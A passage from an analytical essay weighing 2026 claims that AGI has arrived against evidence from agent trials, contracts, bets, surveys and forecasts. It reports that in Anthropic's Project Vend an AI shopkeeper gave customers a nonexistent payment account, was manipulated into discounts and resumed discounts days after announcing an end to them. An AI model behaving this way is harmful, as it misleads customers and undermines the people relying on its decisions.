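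Latent Space compares the $100 it costs to run GPT-6 Astra for two days with the $200 to $1,000 a day that a junior AI engineer might earn. The $100 figure assumes light use, because at the newsletter's own rate of about $6 an hour, it buys less than 17 hours of one agent's time, or about 50 minutes of 20 agents working together. The comparison also leaves out the cost of the time a person spends setting the goals and checking the results. The writers reviewed this model rather than its rivals because OpenAI gave them the most generous trial limits.

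Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested a harder part of the job. They asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. In that paper's method, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments, but their best method achieved only 15% of the improvement that the human researchers' method did.

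This is a demanding human baseline. The researchers published their method because it worked, and many other people presumably spent similar sums that year on ideas that didn't. If Owen and Bye had given several research teams the same problem and budget, the typical team might have achieved much less than 100%. Even so, the result doesn't suggest that AI can replace the people who come up with OpenAI's methods, though an AI intern that can run experiments all night is still very useful to them.

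### Running a shop

In the first phase of Project Vend, in spring 2025, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices, found suppliers and dealt with customers by chat. People from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, did the physical work.

The shop lost money. Claude passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. Customers also talked it into discounts. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all of the shop's customers worked at Anthropic, Claude agreed and announced an end to discounts, but within days it was offering them again. A trial lasting several days could catch this sort of failure.

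Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025, with newer models and better tools for tracking customers and stock. The shop had expanded to New York and London, and few weeks still ended in a loss. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as making Claude check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Staff could still persuade Claude to make bad decisions. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price until someone mentioned that US law bans trading in onion futures.

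Both phases used 2025 models, so they provide little evidence of how a current one would do. They show how much the arrangements around the AI can matter. People designed the procedures that made the shop more profitable, though an owner would normally expect a hired manager to think of those procedures.

### Why successes and failures are hard to count

Sumner's rewrite shows that an AI with a skilled supervisor can translate half a million lines of working software, but another company can't use it to estimate its own chance of success. Sumner had set aside a week to test the idea, and at first he expected it to fail. If it had, he would probably have gone back to his earlier plan of stricter coding rules, and few people would have heard about the attempt.

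*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists recent rewrites at five companies, including Shopify and Discord, which hadn't finished theirs. The list doesn't show how many companies attempted rewrites, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. An industry survey could measure that rate only if companies registered their projects at the start, as drug companies do with clinical trials.

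Failures are hard to interpret for a different reason. They may result from how someone used the AI rather than from what it can do. Sumner says that telling Claude to rewrite Bun without making mistakes would have been a terrible way to do it. An engineer who tried that might have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't handle large projects, even though Sumner succeeded with the same model. Ho also says he could have done much more to help the AI with his three tasks. Still, the engineer's experience and Ho's would show what happens when a busy person gives AI a job in the ordinary way, which is closer to Ng's test than Sumner's 11 days of expert monitoring.

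### Work with a clear check and work without one

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that AI is improving faster on tasks with verifiable answers than on open-ended ones. Epoch found much the same in its own work, where models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that depend on judgment. This explains the most obvious contrast among the cases. Claude could use Bun's test suite to check whether translated code behaved correctly, but Fable 5.1 had no test for whether its graph was too cluttered.

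Four of the other cases fit less neatly, because AI did badly at them even though the results could be checked. ChatGPT made up footnotes it was supposed to copy, which anyone could have checked against the original. Claude could have compared its economic website with the official one. The agents that Owen and Bye tested could measure exactly how well each new training method worked, and the shop's bank balance was always clear.

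A better explanation may be that AI does well when it can check its work as it goes and see what to fix. When one of Bun's tests failed, Claude learned which feature was broken and could keep trying until it worked. But a low score for a new training method shows only that the idea was poor, not how to find a better one, and a bad week's revenue doesn't show which discount caused the loss. This explanation is incomplete, because the copying task failed partly due to early 2026 agents being clumsy with web browsers.

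If this is right, the feedback in Ng's test could determine whether the AI passes. A supervisor who told the AI every hour exactly which sentences to change and which figures were wrong would be doing for an open-ended job what the test suite did for Bun. The AI might then pass even though it couldn't have found the problems itself. It would have to find them if the supervisor gave only a comment such as "this isn't clear enough yet."

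Epoch could test this on its existing tasks. It could give the same AI and several new employees vague comments on some tasks and detailed comments on others, then count how many rounds each needed before Epoch would accept the work. If the AI needed detailed comments every time while the new employees soon managed with vague ones, the AI would still be relying on someone else's judgment to do the job.

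## Whether AGI claims lower the bar and mislead people

Ng's case for a new test depends on the claims that companies announce AGI by lowering the bar for what counts as AGI, and that students and executives make worse decisions because they believe the announcements. Anyone can check these claims without running the test. The public record partly supports the first, but the evidence for the second is much weaker.

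### OpenAI's definition and what its leaders say

Since 2018, OpenAI's charter has defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This is in some ways a higher bar than Ng's, because outperforming humans is stricter than matching a skilled human, and economically valuable work includes plumbing and nursing, which Ng's test leaves out. GPT-6 Astra, the model behind September's claims, completed 20.8% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which are all computer work. It would do better on memos and spreadsheets, but on that evidence it is well short of "most."

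Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that this definition contains a value judgment, because wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward affect which work is economically valuable. OpenAI has also defined AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans," and Johnson asked in response which humans, and smarter at what.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Reporters and researchers disagree about whether he had a definition in mind. AGI Society found none in his remarks. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs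 are coming* (2026) reports that he used the phrase "generally smarter than humans" and attributes it to OpenAI's charter, although the charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work.

Brockman was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognize. He cared more about whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs, however its memory works. That is close to Ng's older emphasis on learning, but Brockman didn't say how fast the system should learn or whom it should be compared with.

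So Brockman didn't really lower OpenAI's bar, because he didn't mention it. Anyone who looked up the charter would think he meant that Astra beats people at most paid work, but the evidence he offered was its speed at using a computer and its score on ARC-AGI-3.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has alternated between using the term AGI and dismissing it. Kahn recounts that in January 2025 Altman wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it," and around the same time told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term." In April, Altman (2026) repeated in *Our principles* that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but did not define the term. By September he was calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast. He may well be right about how people use the word, but the criticism is awkward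 because OpenAI states its own mission in terms of AGI.

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft agreement

For several years, money depended on the definition of AGI. Willison (2026) collected the successive versions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

| Date | Terms on AGI |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft could commercialize OpenAI's technology, but only what came before AGI |
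| 2023 | AGI meant systems able to generate about $100 billion in total profits |
| October 2025 | An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on its technological progress |

The 2023 version, which The Information reported from documents OpenAI had given investors, has almost nothing to do with intelligence. The $100 billion was roughly the most that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive, so the clause protected their return. Apple and Alphabet have each earned about that much in a single year without AGI. A system as capable as any human could also miss the target if competitors with similar systems drove prices down.

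The bar was still hard to clear. Kahn reports that OpenAI told investors it had $13 billion in revenue in 2025 and burned through $8 billion in cash. The financial reason to declare AGI early, which Ng mentioned in August, was therefore weaker after 2023 than it sounds. In March 2023, Microsoft researchers published a paper arguing that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete version of AGI. Microsoft was thus associated with two very different bars for AGI that year, one legal and one promotional.

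The expert panel of October 2025, which lasted about six months, was the closest OpenAI came to accepting the sort of outside check that Ng wants. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," up to a total cap. Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. The announcement doesn't mention the clause, so this is an inference, but the wording is hard to read any other way. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era four months later, OpenAI apparently gained nothing under the contract by claiming AGI, and the contract no longer required anyone to check the claim.

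### Jensen Huang's two declarations

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has claimed twice in 2026 that AGI has arrived. The first claim closely fits Ng's complaint. In March, the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed defining AGI as an AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion, and asked Huang when that would be possible. Huang answered, "I think we've achieved AGI," and added that Fridman hadn't said the company must keep its value forever.

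Kahn notes that few AI researchers would accept this definition. It requires only a single feat, which depends heavily on luck. Later in the same conversation, Huang said there was zero chance that 100,000 AI agents could build Nvidia. If he is right, those agents would not be AGI under Ng's definition, since Huang and his colleagues did build Nvidia.

TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that on an earnings call in August, Huang called AGI a senseless milestone and said it had already arrived for certain tasks. "General intelligence for certain tasks" is close to a contradiction. Eleven days later, on 6 September, he posted on X that "AGI has arrived," without qualifying the claim or defining the term. He congratulated OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra and said it had been trained on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more coming.

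The Next Web points out that Nvidia had a lot at stake, having invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and holding $99 billion in shares of its own customers. Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the data center. His interest doesn't make the claim false, but without a definition of AGI, nobody can say what would make it false.

Huang was also more emphatic about OpenAI's model than OpenAI was. The company's launch posts listed benchmark scores and didn't use the term AGI. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution because, he argued, no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Ng tends to attribute AGI hype to "businesses", but in this case it came mostly from a supplier and one executive.

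### GPT-6 Astra against the tests researchers have proposed

The AGI Society, which lists a conference and a journal on AGI among its activities, responded on 10 September by comparing the public evidence on GPT-6 Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. It didn't run any tests itself. The tests it surveyed go well beyond text, to household robots, driving and automated laboratories.

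The results the society found for Astra were concentrated in a few areas. OpenAI reported scores of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. It also reported 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, when the model could use tools. The society could cite only earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. Nobody had tested Astra directly on several other proposed parts of general intelligence.

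This leaves the AGI claim unproven, but not refuted. The lack of a result for a household robot is not evidence that Astra would be bad at controlling one. But the burden of proof is on the people announcing AGI, and they had most of the means to collect the evidence.

The society also included a test that Gary Marcus cited in his reply to Huang. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on the test in December 2024 as the terms of a bet. Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Both accepted that doing so would be strong evidence of generality.

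| Level of ability | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without invented facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Human experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-caliber books; write Oscar-caliber screenplays; make Nobel-caliber discoveries; turn mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

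The rules resolve several points that Ng leaves open. Ten separate systems wouldn't count, but developers may adapt a system to each task within reason, using roughly $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work. A panel that both men accept will decide, and may take months. The two men left out physical tasks, as Ng does.

Even if an AI did all six tasks in the first two rows, it would still need to do two of the last four. Perhaps nobody alive could meet that standard, which would require understanding films, writing good legal briefs and large programs, and also achievements such as formalizing proofs from many areas of mathematics and winning a Nobel Prize. The first row is also harder than its label suggests, because the two men later specified that the obituaries must match those in *The New York Times*.

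Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. If he were betting only for money, he would need to think AI had at least a 10 in 11 chance of winning, or about 91%. But both men promised to donate their stakes to charity whoever won, and the result decides only who picks the charities. The odds are therefore evidence of Brundage's confidence mainly because he said they reflect it.

In a September reaction to Astra, quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That seems too harsh, because Astra's scores on ARC's games and its formalization of the Navier–Stokes proof bear directly on two of them. The bet sets a stricter condition, 20 successes on 20 papers from different areas, and ARC's grid games are simpler than commercial video games. A panel might reasonably decide that AI has not yet succeeded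 at either task, but it would be much harder to defend the view that no AI has come close.

### Do skeptics keep raising the bar?

Companies make the opposite accusation, that critics keep raising the bar, and it has considerable merit. Suppose someone in 1995 had described a program that could discuss any subject, write software from a plain description, translate speech as people talked and check a proof about fluid dynamics. Most listeners, including most AI researchers, would surely have called it general intelligence. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* observes that GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test barely made the news. If people decide after each success that the skill never required intelligence, no machine can qualify until it beats everyone at everything.

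This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Epoch AI had a sensible reason to drop chart-making from its tests, but if people stop discussing each skill once AI masters it, public debate will always be about what AI still does badly.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. He thinks AGI arrived with those models, because they could do things nobody had trained them to do, and that people who deny this are waiting for superintelligence.

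Some of the skeptics' remarks support him. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first remark is a strange criticism of a machine that is supposed to be at human level, because an AI that could do everything Goertzel can do would be AGI by most definitions.

Kahn traces the term AGI to Mark Gubrud, a graduate student who in 1997 described systems that could rival or surpass the human brain and work in essentially any role that would otherwise need human intelligence. That is at least as demanding as Ng's definition, so the term's history doesn't show skeptics raising a bar that started low. Goertzel's looser version from the 2000s said a system should solve a variety of complex problems and learn to solve ones its makers hadn't anticipated, with a "reasonable degree"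 of self-understanding. Companies and skeptics can therefore each cite an old definition that supports their position.

In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the consultancy Forrester accuses Marcus of shifting the debate from a definition of AGI he helped develop, the ten-part profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, to the ten tasks of his bet, several of which it says look more like superintelligence. But the bet came first, in December 2024, and the profile followed in 2025. Forrester can fairly complain that Marcus chose the harder of the two when he answered Huang, but he hadn't invented it for that purpose.

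Forrester's own bar is very low, because its "competent" first stage of AGI works within a specific domain under close supervision. The Claude agents that translated Bun would meet that standard, and so might much software that nobody calls general. However, Forrester published its criteria in August 2025, a year before applying them, which neither Huang nor Brockman did.

The most serious argument that AGI is already here came from four academics at UC San Diego: Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. They work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science, and Johnson reports that they discussed the question for a year before *Nature* published their invited comment in early 2026. They argue that people attribute intelligence to one another based on what they say and do, and that by the same evidence, current language models have reached the human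 level.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answer in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an extended version of their reply in *Nature*, that such claims confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility. They consider that flexibility central to the historical meaning of AGI. In the preprint, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, they extend the point to fluent writing and even to correct solutions of open mathematical problems. A different objection is that people and language models aren't comparable black boxes, because engineers designed the models and know that they work by predicting text.

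The point about flexibility is stronger than the objection about design because people can test it. When the comment appeared, the best AI system completed fewer than 5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which is hard to reconcile with flexible competence at work. But we can't determine whether a model can animate an advertisement just from knowing that it predicts text, and the models that later completed 41% of those projects presumably still work by predicting text.

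But the four academics have a good answer to the low score, because hardly any individual could do 5% of those projects either. A typical adult can't model an engagement ring in 3D, transcribe a piece of music and draw up an architect's plan, yet we still consider typical adults generally intelligent.

This is also the best reply to Ng. A long series of work trials in different jobs would compare the AI with the whole workforce, so "as well as a skilled human" would require more than any one person could do, and more than the *Nature* comment claims AI can do.

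Whether that is too much depends on who is asking. A philosopher asking whether a machine has human-like general intelligence should compare it with one person. A student wondering which jobs will exist in ten years needs a comparison with the workforce, because an AI that is as versatile as an average adult, but no better than one at accounting, wouldn't threaten accountants. Ng wrote his test for people like the student, and he has kept the same definition for years, so he hasn't moved the goalposts, whether or not others in the field have.

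### Students and chief executives

Ng says he sees high-school students avoid fields because they think AGI will make those fields pointless. The *Harvard Youth Poll* of autumn 2025 found that 59% of Americans aged 18 to 29 saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, more than said the same of immigration or the outsourcing of jobs abroad.

That finding is about worry, and a worried student may still enroll in computer science. Even if students in a survey said they had changed fields because of AI, that wouldn't show that AGI talk was the cause. One student might give up on translation because a free app already translates well, and another might give up on programming because an older sister can't find a junior job. Both could truthfully answer "because of AI" without having heard AGI claims from Jensen Huang or anyone else.

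To separate these causes, researchers could show one group of students a chief executive's statement that AGI has arrived, show another group an accurate account of what current AI does at work, and then ask both what they plan to study. If the two groups' plans were the same, Ng would be wrong about the effect of the hype, even if students were leaving certain fields in large numbers.

Ng would also need to show that the students are mistaken. Someone who avoids a field that AI then takes over has made a good decision, even if the claim that prompted it was exaggerated.

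For executives, there is better evidence about results. In its *29th Global CEO Survey*, PwC (2026) asked 4,454 chief executives what AI had done for their companies over the previous 12 months. Of these, 56% reported neither higher revenue nor lower costs, and only 12% reported both. If these executives had expected quick returns, many were disappointed.

Low returns don't show what anyone expected. A company may have spent a little on a chatbot to see what would happen. Others may have used good software badly, like an engineer who tells Claude to rewrite a large program in one go. The respondents were also judging their own decisions, and they were describing 2025, before most of the models in this year's AGI claims existed. The survey is consistent with Ng's view that executives overrate AI, but it is equally consistent with companies being slow to reorganize around a tool that works.

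Investors, at least, seem to have given AGI claims little weight. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that markets barely reacted to Huang's September post. Economists suggest watching real interest rates (rates after inflation). If people expected AI to make them much richer soon, they would save less now, companies would borrow more to build, and rates should rise. Bond investors could be wrong, or could expect AGI without explosive growth. But if they had believed Huang as Ng fears the public does, his post should have moved prices.

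### The comparison with earlier AI winters

Ng warns that hype could bring on another AI winter. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, which is close to today's definitions of AGI. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government that the field had failed to deliver what it promised, and Britain cut its funding sharply. A second winter followed in the late 1980s, when companies stopped buying expensive specialized computers and the "expert systems" that ran on them.

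The idea of AGI came partly out of the second winter. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s, anyone who talked about building thinking machines was taken for "a nutcase." He and a few others adopted the term because they thought the field had become too timid. Overpromising had made researchers afraid to state the goal, a harm Ng doesn't mention.

The funding parallel is weaker. Lighthill's report did so much damage because AI research depended on a few public funders. AI companies now have paying customers, who won't cancel a tool that saves them time even if a philosopher shows that it isn't AGI. Disappointment about AGI would have to hurt these companies by reducing investment. OpenAI doesn't expect to break even until 2030, according to Kahn. Nvidia owns large stakes in its own customers, so a fall in AI spending would reduce both its sales and the value of those stakes.

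That looks more like the telecoms and internet crash of 2000 than like 1973. Investors lost fortunes, but people kept using the internet more every year. A crash could start for reasons unrelated to AGI, such as data centers that cost more than their customers will pay. Correcting the public's idea of AGI, as Ng proposes, would do little to prevent such a crash. It might make investors more patient, or scare off those funding data centers because they believe in AGI.

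### What AI will do in one or two years

Ng's claim in January that executives overestimate what AI will do in a year or two has held up poorly. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had completed more than a third of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. A company that planned for this in January would have looked gullible. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster.

Some optimistic plans would still have failed. Going by Epoch's tests on its own work, an executive who expected to hand research reports over to AI without anyone checking them would have been disappointed. But a company that followed the general advice to expect less than the industry promises would have underestimated AI in 2026 at least as often as it avoided a mistake.

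Forecasters have been moving in the same direction. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. Everyone who wrote it now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development substantially. Before the update, even the one with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of it arriving before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

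Shane Legg's forecast is for something easier than passing Ng's test. On 25 November he put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Such a system could exist by then and still do worse than a skilled professional in most of Ng's work trials.

Neither forecast is a measurement. The AI Futures Project relies mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one lab, and a lab full of AI engineers is about the best environment for AI. Extending those gains to a hospital's billing office could take years. Legg works for a company that is trying to build AGI. Like Ng, the AI experts whose 2025 estimates PYMNTS cited expected a longer wait, though they answered before this year's progress.

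These forecasts are still hard to reconcile with "many decades," or with the idea that executives' main error is expecting too much too soon. If the AI Futures Project is even roughly right, a company drawing up a five-year hiring plan is more at risk of expecting too little. Both forecasts and the bet between Marcus and Brundage will be resolved at the end of 2027.
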